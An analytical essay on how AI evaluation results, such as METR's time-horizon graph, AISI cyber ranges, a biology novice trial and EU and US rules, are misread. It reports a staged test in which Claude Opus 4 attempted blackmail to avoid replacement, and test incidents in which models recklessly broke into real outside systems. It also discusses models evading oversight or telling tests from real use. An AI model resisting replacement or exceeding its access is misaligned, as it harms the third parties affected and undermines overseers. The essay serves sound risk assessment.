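The best-known graph in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how long a software task a model can finish and gives priority to tests that help it assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how people use the graph. Optimists take it as a sign that AGI is close, pessimists take it as evidence of a coming catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The article repeats MIT Technology Review's description of the graph as "the most misunderstood graph in AI" and says it doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover.

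### How METR makes the time-horizon graph

METR introduced the graph in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people and AI models on the same software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model then makes six attempts at each task. From the results, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. In simple form, the curve is

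success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.
- *s* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a four-hour time horizon and *s* is 1, a made-up value. It would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It would reach 98% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. A model with a four-hour time horizon therefore shouldn't be trusted with four hours of important work.

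GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it was estimated to succeed half the time. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task, and trying again would help only with the mixed third.

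The graph plots each model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Star reports a doubling time of three to four months for more recent models.

### Time horizons read as working hours

CodeSOTA's *Time Horizon*, a page on a benchmark website, defines a time horizon as "how long an AI agent can work autonomously before requiring human correction". METR rejects this definition because the hours measure how long the task took a person. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

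A model can also work for much longer than its horizon. If it solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have shared the work. Each step of a long task, in METR's sense, depends on the last, as in repairing a complicated program where every fix exposes another fault.

### Time horizons read as jobs

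Another common mistake is to apply the number to work in general. Gary Marcus complained about this in *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after the graph appeared. He accepts that the paper makes no claim about tasks in general and blames social media posts for the "unwarranted leap".

Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, agreed with much of this in a METR note on the graph's limits (2026). Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

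Even within software, METR's tasks differ from real jobs. METR's human testers start with only the instructions, while a professional usually knows the project, the colleagues and what went wrong last time. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks part of it.

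METR's own trial of AI coding tools shows that a model's horizon is a poor guide to productivity. According to The Star, developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR later estimated that the tools by then made developers about 20% faster. Kwa explains that estimating the effect on productivity requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and correcting. A model that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

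The gap between the tests and ordinary work remained in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from models' general scores with what OpenAI and Google found when their own staff used the models. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure those longer horizons, so the ratios are stronger evidence against extrapolating METR's graph than against the graph itself. Some of the gap may also come from timing different people. If an employee who knows the code needs one hour for a repair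 and a newcomer needs five, it counts as a one-hour task on the company's scale and a five-hour task on METR's.

### Time horizons read as a countdown

People are tempted to extrapolate a steady trend. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, and calls this "suggestive of short (median 3-year) timelines to AGI". This is not a careless reading, since its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but it still assumes that progress on self-contained software tasks is a good guide to progress on everything else people can do. METR's data can't test that assumption.

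Kwa and colleagues made a narrower forecast that, if their results carry over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Kwa later gave the date as 2030, based on the long-run trend. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes about 6.5 doublings. If each doubling took four months from o3's release in April 2025, a model would reach 167 hours in mid-2027. It would then succeed half the time at month-long software tasks with a clear goal, which falls well short of doing everything a person can.

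Forecasts of what happens next vary even more. Kwa points to a well-known model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Changing the one number that controls how much easier each doubling gets moves the model's forecast for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa says there is little data to set that number. When the Times reporter asked METR's researchers for the chance that AI would begin rapidly improving itself in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%.

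### How precise the figures are

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thinks it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

Long tasks are the main difficulty. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March, METR acknowledged that none of its tasks took over 30 hours, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. By May, it was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

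METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The AI researcher Nathan Witkin, quoted in The Star, had called METR's method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". That is too harsh on the trend, but it is a fair warning against quoting one model's horizon to the minute.

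However, equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one fairly easily, but the next tenfold gain, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement.

METR has since broadened what it measures. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are longer and more open-ended. METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such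 as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The news summary wrongly gives the original graph a doubling time of four months instead of seven.

A risk assessor can learn more from METR's judgements than from its time-horizon graph alone. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on earlier models, information from Anthropic, and an open-ended research task in which the model chose poor measures of success, none of which a horizon in hours would show.

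### A simulated attack described as a real one

METR's graph misleads when people apply it to too many kinds of work. People who misread results from AISI's cyber ranges usually forget that the model faced few defenses.

AISI drew a careful conclusion after Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in three of ten attempts. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, it called the model "at least capable" of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. Each of those conditions narrows the claim, and most companies that an attacker would pay to get into have more than 20 machines and at least some monitoring.

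The specialist press mostly reported the result with its conditions. CyberScoop repeated the words "at least capable" and listed the missing defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* said the range was an easier target than most real networks. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, included "weakly defended" but omitted "small" and the head start.

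The blog monkfrom.earth was less careful. It compared the result to Waymo's first commercial robotaxi ride, in 2020, and wrote that one of the models "drove the entire route". The comparison correctly treats linking the steps together as the new achievement. But Waymo's car carried a paying passenger among other drivers, while the model AISI tested did something closer to a lap of an empty test track.

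Without defenders who respond, the range can't support a claim about companies in general. The head start is a smaller objection than it looks, because attackers often begin with stolen access. RAND also saw one AI model use a break-in that a different model had begun, which saved it time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion could give the next attacker the same advantage.

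### Break-ins during the tests of summer 2026

Despite these limits, the models were also dangerous outside simulations. In summer 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such cases. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

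These incidents are better evidence of real-world ability than any cyber range, because nobody built the targets for a test. They prove that the models can break into some real systems, but they don't show how many. A model that could get into only one network in a hundred would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, so a handful of break-ins is compatible with a low success rate. To estimate the rate, we'd need to know how many systems the models tried and how well those systems were defended.

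Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, argue that the hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of "runaway" models shifts the blame from companies to their products. They are right about responsibility. The testers should have checked the connection, and a company can't excuse itself by blaming its software. But weak security doesn't make the incidents reassuring, because attackers look for weak security.

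The incidents Anthropic described also involve a different threat from the one in AISI's range. The range simulates an attack by a criminal who chooses a company and sets a model on it, but in the incidents nobody intended to attack a real company. A low success rate against well-defended banks would do little to show that a small firm is safe from a model that enters its systems by accident.

### Virology questions and novices in a laboratory

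People often interpret biology tests as predicting how useful a model would be to novices, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out. They commonly draw this inference from the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts wrote its questions in technical language, and leading models outperform experts on tests of this kind.

That inference leaves out the novice, who may not know that anything has gone wrong until weeks later, when the cells are dead.

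Hong and colleagues tested the inference directly. In summer 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

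The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that doesn't cause disease. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
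| All three core tasks, as the researchers assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, as outside forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. This is strong evidence against the idea that an AI with a high score on a virology test can turn beginners into competent virologists. Both the researchers and the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

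The records suggest why it didn't. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong for DNA assembly. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Two in five never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual skill is better learned by watching someone do it than by reading about it.

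### What the trial leaves open

Citing the trial as proof that AI doesn't help would be just as wrong. So few people finished that the researchers would probably have missed a moderate effect. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 17%.

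Other results point to some benefit. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Still, a modest benefit fits the data better than none.

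The trial also used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in its final week, so most of the work relied on older systems. Models have improved a great deal since, and users have had another year of practice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because someone could also use a specialised biology model or software that helps a beginner ask better questions.

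Parts of the trial's design made the tasks easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. A real novice would face all those obstacles, and the trial didn't test whether AI would help with them.

So the trial weakens the claim that models of 2025 gave beginners dangerous skills, but leaves open what models of late 2026 can do. Answering that would take another trial with newer models, preferably a larger one, because a newer virology score can't settle it, however high it is.

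### Blackmail in a staged scenario

People make a similar mistake with tests of how models behave, as opposed to what they can do. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In one version, it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic had written the scenario so that the model could do little except threaten the engineer or accept being replaced.

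Christopher Mims probably had this test in mind when he mentioned a model's tendency towards blackmail. The word "tendency" is reasonable for that scenario, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model often blackmails people. The 84% is a share of staged runs, and estimating how often blackmail happens in use would require multiplying it by how often such situations arise. If they arose once in ten million conversations, the model would attempt blackmail about eight times in a hundred million. Nobody knows the real frequency, and it will rise if more companies let models read their email and act on it.

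## How laws, companies and evaluators use the two kinds of result

The European Union's AI Act uses general measures of capability to decide which models need the closest scrutiny. A code of practice then describes how developers should test those models for particular dangers. American state laws leave far more of the testing to the companies.

### Which models the EU counts as a systemic risk

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could cause serious harm across society. Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials assess with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The bar is relative, because a model qualifies if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models.

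The Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. This number is easier to check than a capability, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and suggested that the European Commission explore thresholds based on capability.

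The Commission itself can also designate a model, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The annex as adopted in 2024, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, includes the model's size, its number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities". The item on benchmarks also covers how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model learns new tasks, but ARC Prize supplies no tools, so an official would need other tests for the rest of the item. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

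According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, these benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk" (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's copy). Many benchmarks are probably strong predictors of generality but not of systemic risk. In one of CAISI's comparisons, a broad knowledge test was a poor predictor of hacking ability. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about established benchmarks in general, which were not designed to measure systemic risks. They used an AI model to compare 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators.

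Using general scores to choose which models to examine is still reasonable. If a harmless model scores highly, its developer has to do some extra testing. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake. A model trained almost entirely for hacking could have low general scores and take little computing power to train, and it might not count as general-purpose.

### What the Code of Practice requires of a test

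The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of a model.

Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and gives adjusting test-time compute, adding tools and training the model further as examples. Signatories must match both the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and the tools and harness it is likely to be used with. A score from ARC Prize's Standard harness couldn't meet this requirement for a model whose commercial version remembers its earlier reasoning.

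Under another appendix, testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs or refusals that lower the results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

The Code doesn't set a number of tokens for tests, so testers have to choose one based on the attacker they have in mind. It describes one attacker in detail, a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but only for its rules on protecting models from theft. If such a group spent a tenth of its money on computing, it could afford roughly 10,000 attempts at the average price AISI reported for its tests with 50 million tokens. A company worried about such a group would find it hard to justify testing its model with only a few short attempts.

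Some developers already adjust their tests in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the requirement with company practice, and lists cyber tests with flexible token limits and weapons tests that count a model as successful if any of five attempts succeeds.

Signatories have to go beyond the score and estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers. They have to add a safety margin in case the tests drew out too little of what the model can do. They also have to show that test results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from the real world. A developer that did all this would supply most of the evidence missing from a pass rate alone.

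### Exemptions that rest on benchmark scores

The Code also uses general scores in its exemptions. A signatory normally has to let independent experts test a model, but not if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already counts as safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

Two published texts differ on which benchmarks these are. The Future of Life Institute's web version requires tests of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the systemic risk. A PDF dated 10 July 2025, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires only "relevant" benchmarks. The difference could matter if, for example, a developer's old model had the scores that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 and its new one had those of Mythos Preview. Their mathematics scores would differ by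 less than one problem, well within the margin of error, but the new model would score 57.2% on the hacking test ExploitBench, against 21.4% for the old one. A developer that treated only the mathematics test as relevant could claim that the models were similar.

The Code has other safeguards against this. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The benchmark runs must also follow the Code's rules on model evaluations, including those on elicitation. Even so, the web version's wording is better, because a general test on which both models score near the maximum can't show that the new one is more dangerous.

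A second exemption frees a developer from the Code's security rules, which guard against theft, if its model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model could be better than a free one at hacking even if it is worse at most other things. The exemption is safe only if the stolen model would be no more dangerous than the free one in any of the ways the Code covers.

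The Commission's AI Office can now check developers' claims about these comparisons itself. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Some politicians want it to go further. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

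### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the two texts as substantially identical. Both cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

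Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company can choose its own harness, token budget and number of attempts, as long as it does what its plan describes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own plan, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. This could discourage precise promises. If a company commits to testing with 100 million tokens and stops at 50 million, it has broken its commitment, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing.

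### Company frameworks and dangers nobody has listed

Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

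The grading scheme describes a clear way to connect test results with decisions. A company first states how much risk it will accept, then chooses a measurable sign of danger and pairs it with a safeguard of a given strength. It might decide that once a model completes a certain cyber range, the model's filters must stop a given share of hacking requests. If the company can't meet that standard, it pauses. No company scored above 25% on the first step, and many frameworks use words such as "severe" without defining them.

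Most companies also scored close to zero on finding risks they hadn't already identified. Threat-focused evaluations can't fill this gap by themselves, because testers design each one around a danger somebody has already thought of. A general-intelligence benchmark might help, because if a model suddenly did much better on unfamiliar problems, its developer would know something had changed and could look for new dangers without deciding in advance what they were. The EU's Code requires some open-ended testing for a similar purpose.

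This works only when scores rise, and those on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low in spring 2026 while models' hacking ability grew.

### General scores as evidence about AI acting alone

Delaney and colleagues propose a more direct use of general scores in their guide for companies that have to report on models they use internally. Such a model may have access to training systems and secret code before anyone outside the company has tested it. They borrow three questions from criminal investigation: whether the model has the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause harm.

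For means, the guide recommends reporting results on ARC-AGI, FrontierMath or Epoch AI's combined index, because older tests of broad knowledge no longer distinguish the leading models. These harder tests measure abstraction and multi-step reasoning.

General scores are more relevant to this threat than to most, because a system acting alone has to explore and plan for itself. But ARC-AGI-3 has been an unstable measure, with the leading models' scores rising from almost zero to almost full marks within months of the guide's publication in April 2026. The guide recommends that companies give regulators the prompts, harness and scoring rules behind each result, which is essential for ARC-AGI-3 because its scores depend so heavily on the harness.

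The guide also asks for evidence more directly related to the danger, including the share of real software tasks in the company's own code that the model can do, how well it can exploit privileged access unnoticed, and whether it can tell a test from real use. Someone deciding whether a model should have access to the company's training systems would find these measures much more useful than a puzzle score.

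A low score can sometimes justify skipping a test. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, which found the model's ability to act as an agent so limited that certain tests for sabotage were unnecessary. This argument is sound if the sabotage requires the ability that the model lacks. But the guide warns that arguments like this one, based on a lack of means, are the most likely to fail as models improve.

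### What a trend in general scores can detect

A combined index is better for showing whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up. This matters for risk because AI systems that help build their successors could leave less time for testing and improving defences.

Suppose a company's best models have gained 10 points a year on an index, with individual models typically landing within 2 points of the trend. Progress then doubles to 20 points a year. After one month, new models are less than 1 point above the old trend, which is too little to notice. After six months they are 5 points above it, which is unlikely to be chance if several models show it. The index can therefore detect a change of pace, but only some months after it began.

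It can't identify the cause. The company might have bought more computers or hired better researchers. Delaney and colleagues suggest records that would help to separate these explanations:

- how much computing goes to experiments that AI models designed, compared with experiments that people designed
- how much less computing the company needs each year to reach the same level of performance
- how teams of people, AI models, and both together perform on matched research tasks

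The index also has to keep gaining harder tests. If its tests reach their ceiling, the trend flattens and could hide an acceleration.

A steady trend on a broad index doesn't rule out a sudden gain in one dangerous field. Hacking might make up little or none of the index, so a separate measure such as Epoch AI's cyber index is useful.

### American comparisons with Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, mixes general and threat-focused tests when it evaluates Chinese models. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 covered mathematics, science, software and hacking. Readers could reach very different estimates of how far China is behind, depending on which of those scores they average.

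| Tests averaged | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 as a share of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 95.0% | 96.2% | 99% |
| All five tests | 58.5% | 79.1% | 74% |
| The two hacking tests | 30.4% | 61.4% | 49% |

Commentators often express such gaps in months. An analyst finds when American models first reached the Chinese model's score and counts the months since then. Like the averages, the result depends on the choice of tests. On the mathematics test, a difference of less than one problem could change the result by months.

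Which kind of result an official should use depends on the decision. An official worried about commercial competition might reasonably use a broad average, perhaps weighted towards the work that customers pay for, but one deciding how to protect hospitals from hackers should use the hacking tests.

For that second decision, knowing what a model can do is more useful than knowing how far it lags, even when the lag is measured accurately. If American models first completed an attack in April and a downloadable Chinese model was eight months behind, then by December hospitals would be exposed to that attack from anyone using a model that no company controls. Kimi K3, for example, trailed the leading American models at writing exploits but still finished AISI's simulated attack once.

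### Reporting a score with its conditions

AISI changed how it publishes results in 2026. It now tests leading models at several token budgets, using very large ones for the hardest tasks. For each budget, it reports how consistently a model succeeds and how hard a task it can solve, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

ARC Prize labels each score with its harness and publishes the cost of the run. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost about $340 per game (the total divided by the 55 secret games). ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Readers can therefore see that the model matched people at the games but was far more expensive.

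A labelled result can still mislead if it is the best of several. The 99.9% was the best of six results at different levels of reasoning effort, and their average was 98.3%. That difference is trivial, but it could be large on a harder test, where picking the best of six noisy results would make a model look more reliable than it is.

People also drop labels when they repeat results, as happened in much of the coverage of Astra's launch. It is therefore safest to state the conditions in the same sentence as the number, or in the next one.

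In Europe, the public may never see some of the conditions under which a model was tested. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Publishing a token budget would seldom do either, so they have little reason to leave it out.

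### One result rewritten for a risk assessor

A headline might report that "Mythos Preview took over a company network in three of ten attempts". A risk assessor could do more with this version:

In April 2026, AISI tested that month's version of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI set up the model's harness and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Performance was still improving at the token limit, so a higher limit would probably produce better results. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test does not show how often the model would succeed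 against a defended company, whether it could gain access by itself, or how many people would try such an attack.

The statement should include the token budget because a smaller one could have reversed the result. If AISI had stopped at 10 million tokens, it would probably have reported no successes in ten attempts.

The assessor can tell from the note about the token limit that the result probably understates what the model could do on this range. The description of the harness should ideally also list the model's tools and explain how the model kept track of a long attack, because another team would need those details to repeat the test.

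The assessor can use this statement to argue for limiting access to the model, or for warning small companies with weak defences. The statement alone isn't enough to estimate the expected number of break-ins.

The date and version matter too. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, so anyone making decisions about that version needed a new statement within weeks.
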